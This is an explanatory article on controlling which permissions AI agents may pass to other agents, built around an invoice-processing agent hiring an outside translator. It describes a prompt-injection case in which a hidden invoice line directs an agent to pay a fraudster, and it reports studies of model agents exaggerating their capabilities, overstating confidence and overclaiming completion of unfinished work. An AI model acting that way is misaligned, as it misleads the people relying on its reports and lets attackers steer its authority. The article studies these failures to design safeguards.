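# Which permissions an AI agent may pass on: meta-permissions and external verifiers

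## Holding a permission and being allowed to pass it on

Meta-permissions and external verifiers are two proposed controls on AI agents that delegate work, and the access it requires, to other agents. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and carrying them out with software tools, such as by reading files, sending messages, running code or making payments. A meta-permission is a rule on which permissions an agent may give to others, to whom, and under what conditions. An external verifier is a party other than the two agents that approves, narrows or refuses a proposed transfer of permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposed both controls in February 2026, on the grounds that an agent can use a permission competently and still be a poor judge of who else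 should have it.

Agents already hand work to one another inside coding tools. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes how Anthropic's model Claude starts subagents that work in parallel, some with read-only access and others with full editing rights. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, subagents inherit the current sandbox policy (the limits on what the software may access) by default, according to OpenAI's documentation. In such a session, one user usually controls the files, the parent agent and the subagents. That is no longer true when an agent hands work to one that belongs to somebody else.

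### An invoice agent and a translator

Suppose a firm runs an agent, A, to process its invoices. A may read the firm's 10,000 invoices and make payments of up to $5,000. Two hundred of the invoices are in Hungarian, a language A does not handle. An outside agent, B, offers to translate them, and would need to be able to read those 200 invoices for one hour. A has never dealt with B and knows only what B says about itself.

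A permission allows an agent to perform an operation on a resource under stated conditions. A's permissions include reading the invoices and paying up to $5,000. The firm is the owner because the data and the money belong to it. If A lets B read the 200 invoices, A makes a grant, with A as the delegator and B as the recipient. B might then pass 50 badly scanned pages to a third agent, C, that specialises in reading scans. The grants would then form a delegation chain from the firm through A and B to C.

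A server that stores invoices usually recognises such a permission by a token, a signed digital credential that states the permission and that the recipient shows when using it. Bucci and Lu point out in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that a credential may authorise a class of actions without recording the purposes or limits that the original owner had in mind. B's token might state "read these 200 invoices until three o'clock" but omit "for translation only". B could then collect prices from the invoices and still pass every technical check.

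A should also hand over less than it holds. Narrowing a permission when passing it on is called attenuation. If P(A) is the set of things A may do and P(B) is the set A grants to B, then P(B) must be a subset of P(A). It is also good practice to limit P(B) to what the task needs. Here A would let B read only 200 of the 10,000 invoices, for one hour, and would not let it make payments.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposed authorisation framework that borrows its notion of delegation from contract law, distinguishes four forms of delegation:

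- full, where the agent acts for the delegator without constraints;
- scoped, where it receives only some of the delegator's actions or resources;
- conditional, where it may act only if certain facts hold, such as the data's being in the EU;
- depth-bounded, where authority may travel no further than a fixed number of steps, K.

These limits can combine. The grant to B is scoped to reading 200 invoices and conditional on there being time left in the hour. If a depth limit also allowed only one onward grant from A, B could do the translation but could not bring in C.

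### Can, may, and may let another

A can have the ability to process an invoice and permission to read it without having permission to let B read it.

People are less likely than software to act without permission just because they can. Bucci and Lu observe that professional norms and personal accountability remind human staff that being able to act does not mean they are permitted to. An automated system keeps ability and permission separate only if it is explicitly designed to, through access controls and checks at the moment of action. Without these, the system's actions are limited only by what it is able to do.

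The difference between using a permission and passing it on gets less attention. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates it with an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. Reading the records requires access to the source. Sending them to a hosted service for processing requires permission to disclose them to that service. Asking another agent to review the draft requires authority to share it, and delivering the report to the final reader has its own conditions. A valid permission for one step does not establish permission for the next. Zhou and Zhang conclude that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it, which is the consequence that matters for A.

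There is a practical reason to keep the right to read separate from the right to share. The firm presumably gave A access because of facts about A, perhaps that the firm has tested it, runs it on its own servers and logs what it does. None of that is true of B. If A's right to read automatically included the right to share, the firm would be extending its trust in A to every agent A might meet.

Attenuation is useful for limiting how much B receives, but it does not establish whether B should receive anything. The grant to B passes the subset test, and it would still pass if B were a careless translator or a front for a competitor.

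A has little evidence about that. Suppose the two agents communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced for exchanges between agents. Each agent publishes an agent card, which Google Cloud's technical reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, defines as a "self-describing manifest". The card must contain a name, a description and a list of skills, but the reference does not mark the fields for the provider's identity and digital signatures as required. Even a signed card would show only who signed it and that nobody had altered it since, not that B translates Hungarian well or deletes the invoices afterwards. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The delegator sees the card, a task number and the task's states, but not the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan.

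Claude also uses descriptions to decide when to delegate to its own subagents, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code. But the user who creates the subagent is the one told to write a clear description, and has every reason to get it right, whereas B's description comes from the side that wants the job.

### The DeepMind proposal

*Intelligent AI Delegation* is a broad framework for how agents might divide tasks, choose contractors, monitor them and settle accounts. In section 4.7, on permission handling, Tomašev and colleagues note that agents need enough access to do their work, but that any access creates some risk. They therefore treat low-stakes and high-stakes work differently.

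In this scheme, low-stakes work has low criticality (failure would do little harm) and high reversibility (its effects can be undone), and it involves ordinary data or generic tools. An agent can hold standing permissions for such work by default, based on attributes that others can verify, such as membership of an organisation, a current safety certificate or a reputation score above some threshold. High-stakes work, such as in healthcare and critical infrastructure, combines high criticality with high contextuality, meaning that the task draws on a large or sensitive body of background information. Standing credentials are not enough for this work, so the agent should get access only when it needs it and only for the duration of the task, with approval from a human or a third party where appropriate.

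The Hungarian invoices fit neither description well. The task looks low-stakes, because the firm can replace a poor translation by ordering another. But the firm cannot undo the disclosure once B has read a supplier's bank details. Tomašev and colleagues count sending an external email as an irreversible act, and showing invoices to an outside agent seems to belong in the same category. The one-hour limit does not help much, since it ends B's access but does not delete any copy B has made. Whether a task is harmless is therefore a poor guide to whether the permission it requires is harmless, and somebody has to decide which of the two regimes applies.

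When an agent passes work on, section 4.7 requires attenuation, which means the delegator must issue a permission restricted to the resources the sub-task needs. The permission must also specify the operations allowed, for instance read-only access to particular rows of a database. This is meant to keep a compromise at the far end of a delegation chain from spreading back through the system. The section adds automatic withdrawal of permissions when an agent's reputation drops or its behaviour looks suspicious, and another part of the paper sketches a token that could carry the restrictions.

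Meta-permissions "may be necessary" to govern which permissions a given delegator in the chain may grant, because an agent may have an ability, and the permissions to go with it, without knowing enough to judge whether other agents are capable or trustworthy. If such an agent still wants to delegate, the paper suggests that it might first have to ask an external verifier, which "would sanity check the proposal" before approving the transfer.

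The paper is a proposal, with no further detail on either idea and no experiments. The three sentences do not settle who would act as verifier, what evidence the verifier would look at, or whether a refusal would bind the delegator. They also leave unclear when the check happens. If A must decide whether to consult the verifier, the arrangement depends on A noticing that its judgement of B is weak, yet the verifier is meant to make up for weak judgement. One way to close this gap is to combine the two remedies in a meta-permission that bars A from making any grant to an outside agent until a verifier approves. The firm's rule would then trigger the check, regardless of how A rates its own judgement.

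### The confused deputy and the wrong recipient

Tomašev and colleagues justify their strict treatment of high-stakes access by citing the confused deputy, an older problem in computer security. Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted to record statistics on how people used the language in a file in SYSX, so it gave the compiler a licence to write files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had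 a valid licence to write in SYSX.

No component broke its rules. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that licensed it, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. A licence covering only the statistics file would have saved the bills, but Hardy warns that a customer could still have named the statistics file and ruined it. His remedy was a token he calls a capability, which both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The customer supplies a capability for the output file, the company supplies another for the statistics file, and the compiler uses each for its own purpose. A customer with no capability for the billing file then cannot make the compiler write to it.

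Language models have brought the problem back in a form that is harder to fix. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a model has no internal boundary between instructions and data. It therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", whose designers can reduce the risk but probably never remove it. An attacker might, for example, send A an invoice with a hidden line telling it to pay $4,900 to a new account. A has a valid permission to pay that sum, so the fraudster can get the money without acquiring any permission.

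Choosing the wrong recipient is a different failure. Suppose nobody tricks A, but it finds B's card convincing and deliberately grants B one hour's access to exactly the right 200 invoices. B then sells the suppliers' bank details. A used its authority for the purpose the firm intended, and B had a valid permission in its own name. Hardy's remedy would not help, because even if A gave B a capability for exactly those 200 files, B would still be the wrong agent to have it. A misjudged B, and a meta-permission or a verifier would have to intervene in that judgment.

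Both failures can also occur in one incident. A hidden line in an invoice might recommend a translation service that the attacker runs, and A might take the line as an instruction and grant the service access, so A's confusion would cause the bad grant. David C advises designers to rely more on fixed safeguards outside the model than on keeping malicious text away from it. A rule that A may grant access only to agents on the firm's own list would be such a safeguard, and it would hold even while A was confused. It would help less if B were honest, competent and on the list, but the hidden line were in an invoice B had to translate.

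## Why an agent that can do a task may be unable to judge another agent

A wants help from B because A cannot read Hungarian, and for the same reason A cannot tell whether B's translation is right by reading it. A delegator that lacks the skill it is hiring for has more difficulty choosing a contractor and monitoring the contractor's work, which are two steps in the framework of Tomašev and colleagues.

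Some of the difficulty would remain even if A could read Hungarian. A's skill with invoices lets it match totals and spot a duplicate bill, but gives it no information about who operates B, what happened to the last client's files, or whether B will hand the work to somebody else.

### What A would need to find out

*Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theory by Castelfranchi and Falcone in which trust is one party's belief that another is able and willing to do something that serves the first party's goal. The paper assesses trust by competence, willingness and safety, where safety means that the trusted party poses no harm. A therefore has to ask whether B translates accurately, will use the invoices only for translation, and can keep them from others. A then has to decide whether the answers are good enough for these invoices.

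| What A has to judge | Evidence that would help | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does B translate invoices accurately? | B's results on Hungarian invoices with known translations | B's operator, earlier clients, anyone who has tested B |
| Will B use the invoices only for translation? | What B did with earlier clients' files; its operator's other business | B's operator, and perhaps nobody else |
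| Can B keep the invoices from others? | A security audit; where B runs and which services it calls | B's operator and any auditor |
| Is that enough for these invoices? | What a leak would cost; what the firm has promised its suppliers | The firm |

Competence is the easiest of these to test. A could take an old invoice that a supplier issued in both languages, remove the bank details, send B the Hungarian version and compare the result with the supplier's own English. Honesty has no comparable test, because a leak would not change the translation. B could translate 200 pages perfectly and also sell the bank details, and A would still record a success.

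The stakes determine how sure A needs to be. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, use a simple rule for when a user should delegate. A finished job is worth r. The user can do the job herself at cost e and always succeeds, or pay an agent a lower fee c and succeed with probability ρ. Delegating is worth rρ − c on average, and doing the job herself is worth r − e, so delegating pays when

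ρ > 1 − (e − c)/r.

Suppose the translations are worth $1,000 to the firm, a human translator would charge $400, and B charges $100. The firm should then use B if B's chance of success is above 70%.

That rule leaves out any harm B might do with what it receives. If using B rather than the human adds a probability q of a leak that costs L, the threshold rises by qL/r. If a leak costs $50,000, a 0.4% chance of one raises the threshold from 70% to 90%, and a 1% chance raises it to 120%, which no translator can meet. The decision can therefore depend more on B's honesty, which A knows least about, than on its skill in Hungarian. A may not know L either, and the firm has a better idea of what its suppliers would do if their bank details leaked.

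### Trusting a translator and trusting a recommendation

Researchers on computer networks faced a version of this problem in the 1990s, when machines had to decide whether to believe what other machines reported about third parties. *Valuation of Trust in Open Networks* (Beth, Borcherding and Klein, 1994) separates direct trust, which means trusting someone to do something, from recommendation trust, which means trusting someone to say who else can do it. Audun Jøsang, who developed formal methods for reasoning about trust, later called these functional trust and referral trust. A patient may trust her family doctor to choose a heart surgeon but not to operate. She may also trust the surgeon to operate without taking the surgeon's advice on accountants.

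If the firm tested A on reading totals and paying suppliers, it has grounds for functional trust. Those tests provide hardly any grounds for referral trust, which the firm also needs if it is to let A choose who else may read the invoices. To test for that, the firm could present A with several outside agents, some of them careless or dishonest, and count how often A gave those agents access. A could do very well on the payment tests and badly on this one.

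Trust may also fail to carry over from one link of a delegation chain to the next. "Taller than" is a transitive relation, because if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Anna is taller than Carl. In *Why Isn't Trust Transitive?* (1996), Christianson and Harbison argued against treating trust as transitive. If Anna had to trust whoever Ben trusts, Ben could add to the parties she relies on without her consent, and possibly without her knowledge.

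Suppose B sends the 50 badly scanned pages to C. A trusts B to translate, and B trusts C to read poor scans. The firm would want to know whether C will keep bank details confidential, but neither belief is about that. B may never have asked, since the suppliers are not its own and most of the harm from a leak would fall on others.

If A and B each choose a sound recipient nine times in ten, both choices are sound 81% of the time, but only if the choices are independent and A and B screen for the same thing. If B chooses scanning services on price alone, the chance that C is honest depends on how many cheap scanning services are honest, not on B's nine-in-ten record at finding cheap ones.

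An agent's record on one job may not predict how well it will do another. *CADMAS-CTX* (2026), a method for deciding when one agent should delegate to another, rates each peer separately for each skill and context. Each agent keeps its own ratings, so two agents with different experience of the same peer can rate it differently. B's good opinion of C might come from C's work on scanned novels, and may not apply to a different kind of job.

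### Judging a partner from its record

Three recent experiments tested how well language models judge a partner when they do have evidence about it. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios involving an imperfect partner. In each scenario, the model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a test, help the partner or take over. The prompt gives the partner's possible reliability, how that can change and what each action costs. With this information, Chu and Huang could calculate the choice with the lowest expected cost at each decision and compare it with the model's.

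One scenario has three jobs, of types X, Y and X. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being good, which means it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and succeeds 30% of the time. The model can delegate to the partner for free or pay for a backup that always works. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, making it equally likely to be good or weak.

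If the partner succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%. The possible software change lowers that to 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 72.5%. The partner's chance of completing the last X job is then 0.725 × 90% + 0.275 × 30% = 73.5%. A failure on that job costs 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 3.18, slightly less than the backup's 3.5. If the first job had failed, the chance of success would be only 51%, and the model should buy the backup. The result of the Y job should make no difference, because ability at Y is independent of ability at X.

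The share of scenarios in which a model got all three decisions right ranged from 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B to 96.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 62.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 81.5% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chu and Huang also used 36 pairs of histories to check whether a model changed its decision when the evidence called for a change and kept it otherwise. Gemini and Sonnet did so in all 36 pairs, but some of their decisions were still wrong. In one pair, the model should have kept an ordinary contract after the partner succeeded and moved to a performance contract after it failed. Both models chose the performance contract after the success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after the failure.

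Six of the seven models also bought tests they did not need. In 74 scenarios, a model could pay to test its partner before work began, and in 32 of these it should have declined. GPT-5.6 Sol always declined. The others each bought between 5 and 29 unnecessary tests, 108 in total. Of these, 61 would have been useless even if free, because the result could not have reduced later costs.

Sonnet used formal audits well but learned poorly from ordinary work. Chu and Huang tested it on two versions of seven tasks. In one version, the best first move was to buy an audit, and Sonnet did so all seven times. In the other, the best move was to divide the work so that the partner's own result would be visible, at a slightly higher immediate cost, and Sonnet never did this. That would be like A paying for a certificate about B and overlooking the option of sending B a single harmless page first.

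Most of the benchmark concerns relying on a partner's work, which is quite different from giving a partner access. Only 17 of the 324 scenarios are about authorisation and responsibility, and another 9 are about sharing entrusted information. The benchmark always counts excessive caution as an error, which is right when the only harm is an unnecessary test or safeguard. But a firm worried about a leak might prefer an agent that is too cautious.

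Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, used a game to test whether models stop checking a partner that keeps being right. Three copies of a model and one scripted teammate each hold an arithmetic puzzle, and the group escapes when one of them volunteers the correct combination of all four answers. An agent can pay a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. An agent that volunteers a wrong combination dies, but if nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random. Chen compared models that remembered earlier games with the same models without that memory.

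When their teammate was always right, four of the six models cut their checks by about 60–85%. GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 checks per game to 0.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 4.9 to 1.3. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checks less, from 1.9 to 1.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, from 6.2 to 5.7, and 99% of its deaths in the games with an unreliable teammate happened because nobody volunteered. Reluctance to trust was therefore harmful in this game, although the payoffs were chosen to make indecision dangerous.

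After the teammate failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at that teammate, compared with 7% in the version without memory. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 left that share unchanged and spread their checks over the whole team, including members that had never been wrong. Two failures in a row also produced much more suspicion than two failures several games apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate in the first case and 24% in the second, although the second included a more recent failure. A model that counted failures, or gave more weight to recent ones, would not behave like this.

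Chen ran only five series of games per model with the reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of failures, so the differences between models are uncertain. The setting was also favourable because any agent could do the arithmetic itself once it had paid its coin, whereas A could pay to see the Hungarian and still be unable to read it.

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between several partners. They first trained two small models to answer questions while seeing the history of two peers, one that had always been right and one that had always been wrong. They then swapped the peers' roles, so that the previously reliable peer gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the history should have done much worse. But when the peers showed their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. Apparently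 it judged the answers by how they looked and mostly ignored who gave them.

Zhou and colleagues propose separating the two judgements. The model first sees only the history, usually five earlier questions and four peers' answers to them, and writes a profile of each peer. It then receives the new question and the peers' new answers, with its profiles in place of the history. Leading models identified the most reliable peer with over 85% precision. In a hostile version, where three of the four peers argued for wrong answers, the method raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 90% to 100%. The set had only 40 questions, so the gain is four more correct answers.

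These results suggest that good models can use a track record, especially when the procedure makes them look at it. But when Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers' roles for models using the new method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40% because it trusted the peer with the good history. A fraudster could exploit this trust by translating ten small batches honestly and stealing the eleventh. Chen's scripted teammate and the peers in *Epistemic Context Learning* could be wrong, but neither study included a partner that did excellent work and misused what it saw.

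### Judging a partner from its own account

A has no track record for B, only B's agent card. Choosing agents by such descriptions is already common. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) describes a design used in Google's and Amazon's agent software in which a coordinating agent picks the agent whose card best matches the task. The paper warns that vague or overlapping cards lead the coordinating agent to give work to the wrong agent. This can happen even if every card was written honestly.

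Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSearchBench*, measured how well agents' descriptions match their performance. They collected 9,759 agents from public platforms such as OpenAI's GPT store, ran candidates on 2,952 tasks, and had a language model score the results. Search methods that compare a task with an agent's description often failed to find the agents that had done well. Of the top twenty agents returned by ToolRet, a search method designed for software tools, 19% counted as suitable for a concrete task and 16% for a task described only generally. These figures may be somewhat low, because Wu and colleagues ran only twenty candidates on each task, and others might also have succeeded. Adding even a few trial runs to the descriptions improved the rankings substantially. The benchmark tests search methods rather than delegating agents, but an agent that finds B through a directory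 depends on such a method before it can judge B itself.

Descriptions get worse when the agent that writes them benefits from being chosen. Arghal and colleagues model this as a game between a user and an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not the job succeeds. The agent privately knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. Some agents are honest and others report whatever earns them the highest fees, but the user does not know which kind she has.

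Agents in this game cannot all keep reporting honestly. If users believed that every report of high confidence was honest, they would blame bad luck for a failed job. An agent could then claim high confidence on a job it expected to fail, collect the fee and keep its reputation. A weak agent can also protect itself by reporting low confidence, because the user then does the work herself and never sees the agent fail.

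Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success on each task. A simulated user updated its beliefs by a fixed rule. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on immediate income, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it knew it would probably fail. It almost never understated its confidence. In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice maths questions. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points when asked directly and by 19.2 points inside the game. The gap between its confidence on right and wrong answers also shrank from 28.5 points to 13.9, so a user could not correct the reports just by subtracting a fixed amount.

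This is evidence about one model and an artificial user, but B's position is similar if its operator gets paid when A chooses it. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) uses an old economic argument about used cars to describe what may follow. A provider that invests in reliability publishes a description that looks the same as an exaggerator's, so it cannot charge more for being reliable. It loses customers to cheaper rivals, and the average quality of the agents on offer falls. If that is right, an agent choosing from cards faces a worse selection over time, even if its own judgement does not change.

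Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) come closest to A's situation in *Toolflation*. They set up a market of ten real data tools that all claimed to provide information from Amazon. They first ran every tool on 30 products and recorded which of 12 facts, such as price or rating, it returned for each, so they knew which tools had returned an answer to each of the 360 resulting questions. The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, a buyer started a new session, received ten tool descriptions of at most 300 characters each, and had to pick one tool. It saw no vendor names, prices or usage figures.

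In 89% of cases, buyers who read the vendors' own descriptions chose a tool that could answer. A random choice would have succeeded in 28% of cases and a perfect one in 98%. Tang and colleagues then gave each tool a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description and was told only to get the tool selected more often. They tried five models as sellers. As the rounds went on, all five claimed that their tools provided more facts, including facts that the tools returned for fewer than half of the products. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers did about as well as before.

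Gemini 3.8 Flash was the exception. Its sellers copied the wording of the most popular tools and listed facts that were missing from the sample output they saw. By the end, each description contained an average of 4.7 such claims, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. The ten descriptions became so alike that buyers chose largely by position in the list, and their success rate fell to about 30%, barely better than chance. In a second market, for Instagram data, it fell from 77% to 40%.

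The experiment tested tools that return data when called, not agents that plan and delegate, and its buyers could not try a tool first or remember a bad one. Under those conditions, choosing by self-description worked well when the descriptions were roughly accurate. Exaggeration did little harm as long as the descriptions still distinguished good tools from bad. Choosing this way failed when they no longer did, and a buyer reading only the descriptions could not tell whether they did.

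A report on finished work can be as unreliable as an advertisement. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that had to review a large set of files and write a one-page brief. When Claude Sonnet 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable, left reviews incomplete, they explicitly overclaimed in about two-thirds of runs. They did so in 24 of 43 runs with subagents and 63 of 85 without, but the models chose whether to use subagents, so the difference may have other causes. If B reports that it has translated all 200 invoices in full, its report is therefore weak evidence that it has.

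### Missing skill and missing evidence

GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly optimal decisions about its partners in Chu and Huang's benchmark, but every prompt supplied the partner's possible success rates, the probability of each, and the rules by which they could change. In the X and Y example, a model could calculate the correct answer, 73.5%, from that information. A has no such figures for B, so Sol's score does not show that better models will soon judge other agents well enough to make new controls unnecessary.

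The same model took part in *Toolflation*, where it had only the sellers' descriptions to judge by. In the Amazon market with the worst exaggeration, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than random choice, as did Claude Code. The two studies differ in many ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, it is hard to attribute the model's failure to poor reasoning, because it weighed evidence about a partner almost perfectly in the other study.

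*CADMAS-CTX* puts the point in a formula. The method represents the belief that a peer will succeed by two numbers, α and β, which can be read as imaginary past successes and failures, so that the estimated chance of success is α/(α + β). It sets the starting values from the peer's declared confidence c and a small weight κ:

α = κc and β = κ(1 − c).

Suppose κ is 2 and B declares 95% confidence. A starts with α = 1.9 and β = 0.1, so its initial estimate is 1.9/2, the 95% that B claimed. If A then sees B succeed once and fail three times, the usual update adds one to α and three to β, and the estimate drops to 2.9/6, or about 48%. A small κ lets a few observations outweigh B's claim, but until A has some, its best protection is to notice how uncertain the estimate is and not delegate the invoices. *CADMAS-CTX* makes some allowance for this by delegating only to peers whose estimated ability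 is both high and sufficiently certain.

Holding back in this way is a skill, but the buyers in *Toolflation* had no chance to show it because they had to choose a tool. Thinking of a small trial is also a skill, as is recognizing that success at one job is weak evidence of success at another. Many models still lack some of these skills. On 24 of their scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave each model the exact probabilities that follow from the evidence, so it only had to make the right decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its earlier mistakes and made five new ones. GPT-6 Luna corrected four and made three new ones. Better information did not help those models much, but training or using a more capable model might.

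Arghal and colleagues come closest to measuring the two parts separately. They calculated that a user who took the language model's reports at face value would lose 68% of the possible gains from delegating because the model exaggerated. A user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated, and made the best possible use of its reports, could recover only 29% of that loss. No user could recover the other 71%, because the reports no longer contained the necessary information. The exact shares depend on the game's assumptions and on one model's behaviour, but they suggest that better judgement on A's side would solve the smaller part of the problem.

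A can get evidence of B's competence by running a trial or by using test results that someone else has published. *DecisionBench* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, gives agents profiles of their peers, written as prose in some versions and as measured pass rates for each skill in others. Pass rates for Hungarian invoices would help A a great deal, but they would not cover B's honesty or security. B's operator holds the useful facts about those, and A cannot obtain them by reasoning harder or ordering more translations. The firm can estimate the harm from a leak before A meets B and use that estimate to set the rules on what A may grant.

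## What a meta-permission specifies

The firm can write its limits on A as a record that software checks whenever A proposes a grant. Tomašev and colleagues leave the contents of such a record open, but a usable one needs eight fields:

- delegator: the agent whose grants the rule governs;
- permission: what that agent may pass on, such as reading invoices but not paying them;
- eligible recipients: the agents that may receive the permission, either by name or by a condition they must meet;
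- required narrowing: how much less the recipient must get than the delegator holds;
- duration: the longest time a grant may last;
- depth limit: the largest number of successive grants, counting the delegator's own as one;
- onward granting: whether this recipient may make grants in turn;
- verifier: whether an external verifier must approve the grant before it takes effect.

The delegator field should identify a particular version of the agent. The firm tested A with one language model, and its reasons for trusting A may not hold if the model changes. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design for signed authorisations, identifies each agent by its cryptographic keys, deployment and model version.

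Listing recipients by name is strict, but the firm has to vet every agent before A can use it. A condition such as "the operator has signed our confidentiality terms" lets A use agents the firm has never heard of, as long as someone can check whether they meet it.

The narrowing field is necessary because a grant can pass the subset test for attenuation without narrowing anything. If A can read 10,000 invoices and lets B read all of them, the grant passes, since every set is a subset of itself. A firm that wants B to get less has to state how much less, for instance by capping the number of invoices.

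The depth limit and the onward-granting field overlap. If the limit is one, no recipient may make a grant, so the onward field adds nothing. If the limit is two, the firm can use the onward field to allow only its own agents to make the second grant. B could then receive invoices from A but not pass them to C, while a translation agent belonging to the firm could pass them to C.

### Using without granting

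Let P(A) again be the set of things A may do, and let G(A) be the set of things A may pass on. If making payments is in P(A) but not in G(A), A may pay suppliers but may not let another agent pay them.

Databases have separated the two sets since the 1970s. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes how users of System R, an experimental IBM database, shared tables. The creator of a table could let another user read it, add rows to it or delete rows from it. That user could pass the permission on only if the creator had added the words WITH GRANT OPTION to the command that granted it. SQL, the standard language for databases, still uses the phrase.

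In one of their examples, a user gets permissions on the same table from two sources. Call this user the auditor. The creator of a table of employees lets the auditor read it, with the grant option. A clerk, who holds broader permissions, lets the auditor read the table and insert rows, but without the grant option. The auditor can now do both things but can pass on only one of them:

P(auditor) = {read, insert} and G(auditor) = {read}.

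If the auditor tries to pass on both, the recipient gets only the permission to read, because System R grants whatever part of a request lies in G. An agent system could do the same or refuse the whole request. Trimming the request lets work continue, but the delegator may then assign a task that the recipient doesn't have permission to finish.

The grant option covers only some of the eight fields. It attaches to a particular permission, and the delegator decides whether the recipient gets the option too. System R also supports narrowing through views, which are virtual tables of selected rows and columns, such as the names and salaries of the toy department. But a user with the grant option may choose any recipient, including PUBLIC, which means every user of the database. The command sets no depth limit or end date, although the creator can later withdraw a grant and the grants that depended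 on it.

Later work on roles includes a condition on recipients. Many organisations attach permissions to a role, such as project leader, and then assign people to the role. *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation* (Zhang, Ahn and Chu, 2003) uses the example of a police department. John, a director, wants Cathy and her staff to collaborate across two projects. He gives Cathy his role and the right to pass it on, and she gives it to her staff as the work requires. If Cathy could not pass the role on, a security officer would have to make every assignment, in a department that works around the clock.

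The framework controls such grants through a relation called can_delegate, which requires the recipient to already hold certain roles. A department could use it to let a leader delegate her role only to sworn officers, not to civilian staff. Zhang and colleagues also allow narrowing, so a project leader may delegate a junior role instead of her own. Other constraints can limit how many people hold a role or prevent one person from holding two roles that should be separate.

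### A yes-or-no answer or a number

The designers of SPKI, a 1990s scheme for signed certificates that carry permissions, disagreed about whether and how to limit onward grants. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison et al., 1999) reports that some wanted no control, some wanted a yes-or-no field, and others wanted a numeric limit.

The case for no control was that people can get around a ban on delegation. Someone who may use a permission but not delegate it can still lend out their private key, the secret code that proves who they are, or sign requests for another person. A ban might therefore encourage worse security habits. Karp's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* makes a similar case against blocking delegation by agents.

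Those who favoured the yes-or-no field used the US Commerce Department as an example. Suppose the department may declare encryption software fit for export and may authorise manufacturers to do the same. It would presumably want a legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it could mark each manufacturer's certificate "no" to forbid passing the authority to another.

SPKI's original design used a number to limit delegation depth, but the group dropped it because nobody could predict the right one. A user at the last permitted step might still need to make one more grant, perhaps to a temporary key on a laptop. A depth limit also does little to control how many parties receive a permission, because it doesn't restrict how many grants each holder makes. If every holder makes ten grants, a limit of three allows 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 recipients. With a limit of one, a single delegator could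 still give the permission to 1,110 recipients by making all the grants itself.

The group chose the yes-or-no field. Ellison et al. illustrate it with a firewall around a military network. The firewall's single entry lets the Secretary of Defense delegate all access. The Secretary passes this authority to subordinates, who pass it to theirs, until an enlisted man gets permission to use one protocol but not to share that permission. The firewall needs no central list of everyone in the armed forces, and each officer decides only about people close by.

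This arrangement suits an organisation that trusts its officers to judge their subordinates, but it suits the firm less well because whoever issues an SPKI certificate fills in the field. If the firm marked A's certificate "yes", A would decide whether to mark B's "yes" too, and if A did, B could decide for C. A number set by the firm would bind B and C even though the firm had never dealt with them. The right number is still hard to predict, and it may be harder for agents that plan their work as they go.

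### Granting without using

A hospital administrator may need to let doctors read patient files that the administrator is not allowed to read. The permission to read is then in G(administrator) but not in P(administrator). Such a grant breaks the usual rule of attenuation, since the doctor gets a permission that the administrator does not hold.

Ellison et al. saw no point in enforcing this separation, because a delegator could create a second key, grant it the permission and use the permission through that key. The hospital administrator could likewise open an account under another name and give it access to the files.

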